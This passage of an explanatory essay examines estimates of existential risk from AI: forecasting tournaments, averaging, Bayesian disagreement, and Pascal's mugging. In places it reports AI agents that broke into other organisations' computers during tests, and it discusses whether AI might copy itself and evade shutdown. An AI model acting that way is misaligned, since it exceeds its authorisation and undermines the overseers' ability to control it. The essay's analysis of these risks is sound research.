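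Narayanan and Kapoor think selection bias makes most published estimates too high. People often go into AI research because they believe AI will change the world, and someone who believes that can easily believe AI might end it. They argue that a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment among people who work on AI safety, and that people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The tournament partly supports their suspicion, since about 42% of its experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Participants who gave higher figures for AI also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that their general outlook, rather than knowledge of AI, explains part of the difference in their AI estimates.

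Selection can also make estimates too low. A researcher who thinks her work has a 20% chance of killing everyone may leave the field and so be missing from next year's sample of people who publish about AI. Those who stay often have careers and shares that depend on AI being safe enough to sell. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions where little usually changes within a year or two. Betting on the status quo works well on such questions, but the habit would make any forecaster slow to recognise a break with the past.

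Narayanan and Kapoor mention that forecasters may have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they set these aside because they think the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict freedom. That may be a fair rule for politics, but we can't use it to judge whether the estimates are too high. Correcting only for errors in one direction will bias the number.

The format of the question may affect the estimate more than who answers it. In a survey of the public connected with the tournament, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A member of the institute's staff comments that the format probably affected the tournament's participants less, because most experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. Nobody had measured how much less, and even an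 effect a thousand times weaker would have changed the answers by a factor of a thousand.

### What averaging can repair

Combining many forecasts usually improves accuracy. On the tournament's short-run questions, the median of everyone's answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. The reason aggregation helps is well understood, although Narayanan and Kapoor say it is unclear, and the same reason explains when aggregation fails.

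Suppose every forecaster's answer is the truth plus a bias b that they all share, plus an individual error that is independent of everyone else's and has variance σ². If we average n of them, the expected squared error is

b² + σ²/n.

If b is 5 percentage points and σ is 10, a typical individual is wrong by about 11 points. The average of 100 people's estimates is wrong by about 5.1 points, and the average of a million by 5. Asking more people averages out their individual errors but not the error they share.

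This happened with the tournament's AI questions. Both groups expected less progress than occurred, and no way of combining their answers could have predicted more progress than any forecaster expected. On questions like these, the organisers can measure the shared bias once the outcomes are known and correct for it next time, but they can never do that for extinction.

Someone also has to decide how to combine the answers. If nine people say 0.1% and one says 50%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is 5.1%. The mean is the right credence for a person who thinks each of the ten is equally likely to have the correct probability. The median is safer if she suspects the tenth person was careless or showing off. The institute reports medians for extinction, so a few alarmed participants have less effect on its figures, even if they know something the others don't.

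Even forecasters with strong records disagree, so relying only on them still requires choosing whose estimate to use. A commenter on the institute's announcement says that Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an outstanding record, and the prediction website Metaculus both gave higher estimates of AI risk than the typical superforecaster. Hadshar lists Metaculus's estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 as 1.9%, five times the superforecasters' median. The commenter admits that this is a very small sample and that these forecasters belong to overlapping communities.

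The two groups have at least moved closer together on the speed of progress. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its current panel when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, using a demanding definition. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median years of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, among futures in which AGI arrives before 2100. Over the previous nine months, as new evidence appeared about what AI could do, superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's impact by about twice as much as experts.

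A pooled estimate of extinction risk from the tournament would mostly reflect whom the organisers recruited. The extinction medians came from 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts, so a single median of all 117 would be much closer to the superforecasters' view. If the institute had recruited 88 AI experts and 29 superforecasters, the pooled median would have been several times as high.

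## Can people argue productively about subjective estimates?

Even if pooling forecasts can't show whether 3% or 0.38% is closer to the truth, the people who hold those credences can still try to persuade one another. Anyone who gives a probability of doom has many other credences too, and a critic can ask whether they fit together and fit the evidence. A probability of doom is therefore open to challenge, although some critics expect argument to be futile because they think a subjective number is like a favourite colour, which nobody can refute.

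### What a critic can attack

Suppose someone puts the probability of doom at one in a million. She gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and says such an attack would raise her estimate of doom to one in a thousand. These numbers are incoherent, so she has to change at least one of the three. The probability of both the attack and doom is 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times her overall estimate of doom.

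Her mistake was to break a general rule. A coherent person's credence today is the average of the credences she might have after learning something new, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues point out in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that this tightly limits how likely a sceptic can think she is to become much more worried. If she puts doom at 0.1%, she can't also see more than a 10% chance that new evidence will take her above 1%, because those cases alone would push her average above 0.1%.

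The rule also means that if an event would make a forecaster less worried, its absence must make her more worried. One forecaster in their project, under the alias Zoe, expected to be slightly less worried if evaluators found by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves and evade shutdown, because such a finding would show that the evaluators were doing their job well. Zoe should therefore be slightly more worried if 2030 arrives without such a finding, and a critic can ask whether she really believes that.

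Coherent forecasters may still have ignored evidence. AI has progressed faster than the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected. If they don't raise their estimates of doom in response, they should be able to explain why.

Some people overstate the strength of evidence. Its strength is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a company catches one of its AI systems stealing money, and someone says this is a hundred times more probable if AI will cause an existential catastrophe than if it won't. A critic can ask how probable such a theft would be if AI never causes one. If the answer is 20%, the likelihood ratio can't be more than 5, because the theft can't be more than 100% probable if AI does cause one.

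### How shared evidence moves two people

Bayes's rule determines how far evidence should move a person. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds.

Suppose Ann gives existential catastrophe from AI a 1% probability and Ben gives it 30%, and both accept that a new piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3. Ann's odds go from 1/99 to 3/99, which is a probability of 2.9%. Ben's go from 3/7 to 9/7, a probability of 56%. Both are now more worried, but the gap between their estimates has grown from 29 percentage points to 53.

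The gap looks different in log-odds, the logarithms of the odds. Multiplying the odds by 3 adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to each person's log-odds. Ben's log-odds were 3.75 higher than Ann's before the evidence and are still 3.75 higher afterwards. If they keep finding independent evidence of the same strength, their probabilities change like this:

| Pieces of evidence | Ann | Ben | Gap in percentage points |
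|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 30% | 29 |
| 1 | 2.9% | 56% | 53 |
| 3 | 21% | 92% | 71 |
| 5 | 71% | 99% | 28 |
| 10 | 99.8% | 99.996% | 0.2 |

Someone who saw Ann and Ben after three pieces of evidence might conclude that arguing had polarised them, although both had responded correctly. By the tenth piece, their starting points hardly affect their estimates.

### When opinions converge

The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). They considered two people who assign zero probability to exactly the same events and who both apply Bayes's rule to the same endless series of observations. Each should be certain that their predictions about the rest of the series will eventually become as close to each other as anyone likes.

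Evidence can take a very long time to change someone's estimate. Someone who puts the probability of doom at 0.12% needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 208 to reach 20%. Five independent pieces with a ratio of 3 each are enough, but she needs 56 if each has a ratio of only 1.1, and much of the evidence about doom is weak in this way.

Ann and Ben also converge because they interpret the evidence the same way. If Ann thought the likelihood ratio was 1/3 rather than 3, the first piece of evidence would lower her estimate to 0.3% while raising Ben's to 56%.

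*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes another theorem, by the game theorist Robert Aumann, about rational people who start with identical priors, meaning the credences they had before seeing any evidence. If their present credences are common knowledge, so that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on, they must be equal, even without new observations. Another careful person's opinion is evidence about what she has seen, so it should affect yours. But the theorem doesn't apply to people who started with different priors, and the paper notes that the assumption of identical priors is problematic.

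### Twenty-two people try to agree

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested how far the two sides could come together through argument. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had each put the probability of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament. It also recruited 11 safety researchers and generalists who were concerned about AI, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

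Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. A crux was a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the risk, usually one that would be answered by 2030.

The catastrophe they forecast was narrower than most definitions of doom. It included only extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. As in the tournament, a future in which machines permanently ruled over living people didn't count. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected to this focus in a comment on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues,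 2024). His probabilities were otherwise similar to the concerned group's, but he thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general.

| Median probability of catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% in log-odds, and arguments between the participants don't explain all of the change. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because, they said, governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

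The two sides did seem to understand each other. In a survey afterwards, each side's list of the other's best arguments was much like the other's own list. For example, the concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing every human would be very hard, and the sceptics knew that the concerned participants expected competition to make companies careless. The sceptics weren't complacent, either. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

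Opponents who work together often fail to change each other's minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had done research with their critics whether these collaborations had changed anyone's beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated.

### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Forecasters spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising and about an hour on each of four they studied in more depth. For every question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. The table gives the median estimates for some of the questions. In it, "alignment" means making AI pursue the goals people intend.

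| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: catastrophe if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: catastrophe if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Most people who have studied alignment carefully accept a theoretical solution | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
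| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |

For each group, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This may be sensible, because if someone whose judgement you trust changes her mind, she has probably learned something. But if both sides rely on this, each can wait years for its own experts to change their minds first. The median sceptic would not change her estimate at all if the alignment researchers halved theirs.

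The question about evaluators reduced the disagreement between the groups the most. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two participants, given the aliases Blake and Yael, whose disagreement the question would reduce by the median amount.

| | Chance of the finding | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake, a sceptic (now at 0.2%) | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
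| Yael, concerned (now at 22.9%) | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

The two groups are now 22.7 points apart. The finding would increase the gap to about 30 points, and its absence would reduce it to about 19. The researchers average the groups' forecasts to get a 22% chance of the finding, which makes the expected gap about one point smaller than today's. Their own logarithmic measure gives a reduction of about 5%. They conclude that any single question with an answer by 2030 could explain only about 5 to 10% of the disagreement.

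Even this small convergence depends on averaging Blake's and Yael's forecasts. Yael can't expect her own credence to fall, because a coherent person's expected future credence equals her current one. Blake thinks the finding is unlikely, and so expects Yael to become less worried when it fails to appear. If they agreed on how likely the finding was, the expected gap would stay at 22.7 points.

The researchers didn't ask how people would react if several surprising things happened together, which might change their estimates much more. The sceptics' estimates were also so low that they couldn't coherently expect large changes. Some conditional estimates were shaky too. The question of whether AI would kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events came in two versions, and the concerned group's median probability of a later catastrophe if it did was 37% in the quick version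 and 17% in the longer one.

One question divided people on the same side. It asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Of the 22 participants, ten thought this would make a catastrophe more likely, eight less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Vincent and Stella, both in the concerned group, disagreed sharply:

- Vincent thought that such growth would mean that AI was very powerful and therefore dangerous. Vincent gave a catastrophe a 60% chance if the growth happened and 14% if it didn't.
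- Stella noticed that the question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control. Growth that counted would therefore mean that people had learned to control very powerful AI. Stella gave 1% if the growth happened and 20% if it didn't.

Their estimates imply likelihood ratios of about 3.5 and 1/11. But Stella's reason depends on a detail of the question that Vincent may have missed, so they could make progress just by discussing what the question meant.

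The groups differed most about the more distant future. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the sceptics. But when the institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected long delays before AI could do the remaining tasks, work well with physical objects and spread through the economy. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group put the chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI, including a large fall in population or well-being, at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

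They also trusted different kinds of argument. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived. Blake pointed out that predictions of disaster from overpopulation, Halley's Comet and the millennium bug had sounded well reasoned and proved false. This is fair evidence that such predictions are often exaggerated. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because anyone alive to check old predictions of human extinction will find that all of them were wrong.

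### Do the sceptics just not know the arguments?

Field offers another explanation for the disagreement, based on a survey of 111 people who work on AI or study it at graduate level. He asked how strongly they agreed with various statements, and their answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that we can always switch it off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Others saw it as an agent that could escape control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

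Only 21% knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and people who knew it less well were more likely to call the risks overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than from disagreement with it. He calls the relationship strong, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

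Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts. One was by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about the problem of controlling AI, and another was an ordinary news article that didn't mention catastrophe. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between the texts' effects were too small to distinguish from chance. A few minutes of reading may be too little to change people's minds, but the sceptics in the institute's project read and argued for 80 hours and still gave a median estimate of 0.12%.

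About nine in ten of the people Field contacted didn't reply, and most of the safety researchers who did came from the fellowship programme that funded his work. His respondents also rated statements instead of giving probabilities. Of these respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that these risks are generally overstated. Someone could consistently agree with both statements whether she put the risk at 1% or 10%.

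### Which conditions have evidence?

People who can't agree on the overall probability of doom can argue about each of its necessary conditions separately. As of late 2026, there is much more evidence about some of these conditions than about others.

The best evidence is about what AI can do. The evaluation group METR measures how long tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. For the best systems, this length has risen from a few minutes in 2023 to many hours in 2026. Someone who expects progress to stop soon now has to explain why a years-long trend will end. But METR's tasks are mostly computing problems with clear measures of success, so it takes further judgement to conclude that AI will become equally good at politics or military strategy.

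There is also some evidence about whether AI systems will act against their developers' wishes. In 2023, sceptics complained that this danger was purely theoretical. In 2026, developers disclosed several incidents in which AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, did things that nobody had authorised, such as breaking into other organisations' computers during tests.

How much these incidents should change anyone's mind depends on the likelihood ratio. Agents might do such things because they are starting to seek power or because they pursue an assigned task too single-mindedly. Suppose the incidents had a 95% probability if AI is going to cause a catastrophe and 60% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.6, which raises a 0.12% estimate of catastrophe to 0.19%, or a 20% estimate to 28%. Someone who replaces the 60% with 10% should raise her estimate much more, and she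 can argue with someone who accepts the 60% about what else would produce such behaviour.

Nobody has data on whether machines that sought power could take it from all of humanity. There are only analogies, such as what humans did to other species, and arguments about how hard it would be to stop a machine that can copy itself. Since this condition hasn't been tested, evidence about the others can't bring the two sides' estimates very close. If everyone became certain that people will build sufficiently powerful machines by 2070, Carlsmith's estimate from his three-premise argument would rise from 4.6% to 7%, and Soares's from 77% to 90%.

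### Are numbers better than words?

Numbers may be useful even if argument changes people's minds so little. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) that they are a convenient way to say how likely we think something is, including an event that can happen only once. English has few words between "unlikely" and "almost impossible", but 10% and 0.1% are very different risks.

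Words also mean different things to different people. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), Richards Heuer reports that 23 NATO officers gave widely varying percentages when asked what common probability expressions meant. Someone who calls the risk from AI "negligible" and someone who calls it "real" may both mean 1%. If they do disagree, words make it harder to notice when their beliefs are incoherent or to work out how much new evidence should change those beliefs.

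Numbers can be useful even for events without a close precedent. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. The invasion began on 24 February. The rising figure showed that forecasters were becoming more worried while some newspaper articles still said an invasion was unlikely. One success doesn't prove that the forecasters were well calibrated, and they had the advantage of fresh news about troop movements and a question that would soon have an answer.

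Critics reply that a single number suggests more knowledge than the person has. Someone who says 5% after studying thousands of similar cases sounds like someone who says 5% because it feels about right. Alexander accepts that a probability doesn't show how much the person giving it knows, but he thinks it doesn't have to. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and 50% is also a reasonable credence that a coin bent in an unknown direction will land heads.

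Suppose the fair coin and the bent coin each land heads in eight of their first ten tosses. The probability of heads on the next toss is still 50% for the coin known to be fair. For the bent coin, it rises to 75% if we started by treating every possible degree of bias as equally likely. So two people can give the same probability for the next toss but differ greatly in how easily evidence would change their minds, which anyone relying on their forecasts might want to know.

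### Ranges and stated confidence

Some philosophers think that a person with little evidence shouldn't have a precise credence. They represent her opinion by a range, called an imprecise probability. For example, she might say that the probability of doom is between 1% and 20% and decline to choose a number within that range. She updates by applying Bayes's rule to every number in the range. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 changes her range to between 2.9% and 43%.

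A range reflects weak evidence better than a single number does, but its ends can be as hard to justify. Someone who can't say why her credence is 5% rather than 6% may not be able to say why her range stops at 20% rather than 25%. Widening the range to include every probability between 0 and 100% doesn't help. Any amount of inconclusive evidence would move each number in the range to another number in the same range. The range as a whole would stay the same, so she could never learn from METR's measurements or the incidents of 2026.

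The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser suggest a compromise for national security advice in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018). They want analysts to give a probability and then separately describe their confidence in it, including how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions vary, and how much new information might change the estimate.

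Someone who followed their advice might estimate a 5% chance of AI doom by 2100. She could add that she has good evidence about AI's growing abilities but almost none about whether it could overpower humanity, that thoughtful people's estimates range from 0.1% to 50%, and that a serious incident could easily double hers. An insurer who gives a driver the same 5% chance of crashing next year could say that the figure is based on the records of thousands of similar drivers, that rival companies' estimates are within a percentage point of it, and that another year of records will hardly change it.

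## What is Pascal's mugging?

A person can admit that her estimate of the risk from AI has little evidence behind it and still argue that the stakes are so high that the exact number hardly matters. Critics who call this argument a Pascal's mugging compare it to a puzzle about a man who gives away his wallet in return for a ridiculous promise. The puzzle is a version, with finite stakes, of an argument about God by the seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal.

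### Pascal's wager

Earlier philosophers had tried to prove that God exists. Pascal thought that reason couldn't settle the question, and argued instead that believing is the best bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* presents the choice as a table of values:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

The infinity sign stands for eternal happiness, and the other three values can be any finite numbers. If p is the probability that God exists, the expected value of wagering for God is

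∞ × p + f₁ × (1 − p) = ∞,

while the expected value of wagering against God is finite. Pascal began by treating God's existence like the toss of a coin, with equal chances on each side, but he saw that the argument didn't need this. A trillionth of infinity is still infinity, so anyone who gives God's existence any probability above zero should wager for God.

The best-known reply is the many-gods objection. Wagering for any god who might offer eternal happiness has infinite expected value, and nobody can worship all of them. The French philosopher Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason the same way as Pascal. More such gods are easy to invent. James Cargile imagined, for every real number, a god who likes contemplating that number more than doing anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention a "perverse master" who punishes those who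 wager for him and rewards those who don't.

Some defenders of the wager answer that we should choose the most probable of these gods. That rule is sensible, but it doesn't follow from Pascal's reasoning, because any chance of an infinite reward, large or small, has the same infinite expected value. The problem remains even if there is only one possible god. Someone who tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads also has an infinite expected value. So does someone who ignores the question and eats a hamburger, since there is some chance that she will end up believing anyway.

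A critic can therefore escape the wager by refusing to put infinite values into the table. The mugging works without them.

### Five dollars or 3↑↑↑↑3 lives

In the case that Yudkowsky (2007) describes in *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger demands five dollars. If he doesn't get it, he says, he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. (In the film *The Matrix*, the world that people see is a computer simulation.) The arrows are a way of writing very large numbers:

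- 3↑3 = 3³ = 27.
- 3↑↑3 = 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987.
- 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it.

The fourth arrow makes a number so large that even the height of its tower is impossible to imagine, but it is still finite.

Yudkowsky was thinking about Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor. It bases a hypothesis's probability on the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the probability. The stranger's story needs a simulated world, a larger world outside it and a man with access to both, so its probability is extremely low. Suppose a program describing the story takes a million bits. The probability is then 1 divided by a number with about 300,000 digits. But even 3↑↑4, which is far smaller than the number in the threat, has about 3.6 trillion digits, and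 multiplying it by the probability removes only about 300,000 of them.

If the victim still refuses, the stranger can add another arrow. This might lengthen the program by eight bits, which would make the story 256 times less probable. But going from two arrows to three raises the number of victims from 7.6 trillion to a tower of 7.6 trillion threes.

The many-gods objection doesn't obviously help here. In this case, the objection is that the stranger might kill everyone if he does get the money, or another stranger might. Yudkowsky answers that infinite payoffs cancel easily because they are all the same size, but finite ones cancel only if their probabilities match exactly. When a commenter objected that paying might be as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them, another replied that people keep their word more often than chance. Even if this makes paying only slightly more likely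 to prevent the deaths than to cause them, the number of lives can be large enough to make the difference matter.

Yudkowsky said he would sooner doubt his understanding of rationality than pay, but he couldn't satisfactorily explain what was wrong with the calculation. He worried that an AI programmed to follow it would hand over the money, and might even sacrifice the Earth for a tiny chance of saving 3↑↑↑↑3 lives.

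### Pascal loses his wallet

Nick Bostrom retold the story in *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a dialogue with Pascal as the victim. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to bring Pascal twice the value of his wallet tomorrow if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal refuses this offer and then one of ten times the value. He puts the chance that the mugger will keep his promise at about 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the value.

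At those odds the offer is worth twice the 10 livres in Pascal's wallet, but he refuses again because he thinks the mugger is much less likely to bring him 20,000 livres than 100. Baumann (2009) notes in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger doesn't object to this reasoning.

The mugger then offers a different kind of reward, claiming to come from the Seventh Dimension and to have magical powers that can give Pascal any finite amount of happiness. Pascal thinks that 2,000 happy days are exactly twice as good as 1,000, and he values his wallet at one happy day. He thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) chance that the mugger has these powers and would use them to keep any promise, however extravagant.

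If p is Pascal's credence and N is the number of happy days the mugger promises, paying has the higher expected value whenever p × N is greater than 1. Pascal breaks even when N is 1/p, which is 10 quadrillion days. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which is worth 100 days in expectation, or 99 more than the wallet is worth. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics, so he pays.

He could have refused and said that, on reflection, he trusted the mugger even less. But if the mugger can make a new offer each time, this only delays the loss:

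| Pascal's credence | Break-even promise, in happy days | Promise worth 100 wallets |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁸ |
| 10⁻¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ | 10²¹ |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10¹⁰² |

Pascal can lower his credence by a factor of a thousand, and the mugger can make up for it by adding three zeros.

### Why doubt has trouble keeping up

Pascal's mistake may be naming a credence before he hears the promise. If his credence p(N) depends on the size N of the promise, he keeps his wallet as long as N × p(N) never exceeds 1.

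Pascal is safe against every promise only if his credence p(N) falls at least roughly as fast as 1/N, however large N gets. Suppose it fell more slowly, with p(N) = 10⁻¹⁶/√N, so that a promise a hundred times bigger made him only ten times more doubtful. The expected value of paying would then be 10⁻¹⁶ × √N, which exceeds 1 once the mugger promises more than 10³² days.

This was reasonable when the mugger was offering money, because few people carry 20,000 livres, but it is harder to defend when he offers magic. Most of Pascal's doubt is about whether anyone has such powers. If somebody can create 10¹⁸ happy days from nothing, it isn't obvious that he is a thousand times less likely to be able to create 10²¹. A bigger promise may also be more likely to be a lie, but a liar who has already promised 10¹⁸ days has little reason to go higher.

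Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, imagine Pascal trying to protect himself with a formula. He says that his credence in receiving N days is

1 / (1,000,000 × (N + 1,000)).

Any single promise is then worth less than a millionth of a day. The mugger responds by introducing his boss. For every promise of N days, she says, another 2ᴺ people from the Seventh Dimension are silently promising Pascal the same. Pascal gives this a probability of one in 1,000 quadrillion, but by his own formula even a promise of 84 days is now worth about a day and a half:

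2⁸⁴ × 84 / (10⁶ × 1,084 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 1.5.

Pascal can change the formula so that his credence falls exponentially, and keeping the wallet then comes out better in his calculation. But the mugger asks what reason Pascal has for the new formula, apart from wanting that result, and Pascal can't think of one.

The mathematician Peter de Blanc, who had discussed a variant of the problem with Yudkowsky in 2006, proved that it can arise without a mugger. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), he considers an agent that gives a positive probability to every hypothesis that a computer program could express and that fits the evidence so far. The probabilities can shrink very quickly, but each must stay above a positive limit that a program could calculate for that hypothesis. The agent's values are also computable and have no maximum.

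The outputs of some programs grow faster with program length than any formula a computer could calculate. De Blanc uses these programs to construct hypotheses whose payoffs grow faster than their probabilities shrink. The agent's expected-value calculation then has infinitely many terms with an absolute value of at least 1, so the sum does not converge to a finite total. In a 2009 sequel, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, he concludes that a similar agent has "no way to choose between policies using expected utility".

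### What the victim has to believe

Both muggers name only finite payoffs. When Bostrom's Pascal says he is starting to doubt the mathematics of infinity, the mugger says his own powers are "strictly finite". So someone who rejects Pascal's wager because nothing could be infinitely valuable still has to explain why Pascal should not hand over his wallet.

The mugger relies on three of his victim's beliefs. The first is that value has no upper limit. If nothing could be worth more than a million happy days, a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of the best possible reward would be worth at most a ten-billionth of a day, and no promise would be big enough. The second is that he should choose whatever has the highest expected value, however unlikely the payoff. The third is that he should never give a probability of exactly zero to something that is merely very hard to believe. If he gave the mugger's promise a probability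 of zero, its expected value would be zero no matter how many happy days the mugger offered. Philosophers have tried giving up each belief, but all three are hard to abandon.

### A mugging without magic

Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic with research on existential risk. A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint, and hands him extracts from Bostrom, Toby Ord and the philosopher Nick Beckstead about how long humanity might survive. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century, there could be ten quadrillion future lives.

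The stranger then explains that a secret organisation is preparing a plague that will kill everyone. The brewery that makes the beer also develops vaccines, and it needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill and finish one in time. Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion. If the plague is real, he gives the pint a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference. The expected number of lives saved is

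10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 10.

Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early from some other cause, so they agree to divide the benefit by 100. That leaves a tenth of a life, or 2,000 days if a life lasts 20,000 days, and Pascal buys the pint. (The dialogue gives 200 days, which doesn't match its other figures.)

This mugger doesn't invent the payoff, and Pascal can check it in published work. The mugger also can't increase it whenever Pascal refuses, because it depends on how many people the Earth can support. The result therefore depends more on Pascal's credences. Pascal says "Oh, I don't know" before choosing one in a million as the chance that the pint makes the difference. At one in a billion, the pint would have been worth two days, and at one in a trillion, about three minutes.

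Balfour's mugger then warns Pascal that he will face the same problem for the rest of his life, even if nobody tries to trick him. Driving to one shop might take him past an embassy, where he could crash into an envoy who was about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers with an equally far-fetched story about the other shop, whose bright orange packaging might make some future leader more aggressive. The mugger agrees that both stories are possible, but doubts that their probabilities are exactly equal. With ten quadrillion lives at stake, a difference of one in a quadrillion is worth ten lives, which is more than enough to determine which shop Pascal should choose. Hiller and Hasan think that at least some of these risks balance, but they don't give their reasons.

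### Minute and unanchored probabilities

The probability that the mugger's claim is true is both minute and unanchored, meaning that no evidence lets us estimate it even roughly. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* points out that the term requires a very small probability as well as high stakes, though people sometimes apply it to any high-stakes decision.

*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's story and separates the problems that these features cause. The minute probability creates a problem of principle because, by expected-value reasoning, people should make sacrifices that will almost certainly achieve nothing, as long as the possible benefit is large enough. Better evidence wouldn't remove this problem. In an honest lottery with ten quadrillion tickets and a guaranteed prize of 1,000 quadrillion happy days, anyone can calculate the chance of winning. Giving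 up one happy day for a ticket is well worth it by expected value, yet it still seems odd to say that Pascal must do so.

Because the probability is unanchored, Pascal can't tell whether to accept the offer. If his credence in the mugger is 10⁻¹⁶, the offer of 1,000 quadrillion days is worth 100 days. If it is 10⁻¹⁹, the offer is worth a tenth of a day and he should refuse. He has no evidence favoring either figure, and people are bad at estimating such small probabilities.

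Russell shows that honest mistakes can also favour the mugger. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, and Pascal is equally likely to estimate 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻¹⁴. His average estimate is then 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, nearly four times the correct figure.

A probability can also be poorly grounded in evidence without being tiny, like the probability that a badly bent coin lands heads. Pascal wrote of God's existence that "Reason can decide nothing here". Some philosophers conclude that a person who can't settle the question by reason needn't assign God's existence any probability at all, but Pascal started from a probability of one half.

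## What answers to Pascal's mugging exist, and what does each cost?

Almost everyone would keep the wallet, but it is hard to justify keeping it with a rule that doesn't lead to bad decisions elsewhere. Some philosophers deny that any reward could be big enough to compensate for such a low probability, and others would ignore outcomes that are improbable enough. Two other proposals still use expected value but give Pascal reasons to expect much less from the mugger. A few philosophers accept the mugger's reasoning.

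### A limit on value

Suppose extra happy days matter less and less as they pile up, so that N of them are worth

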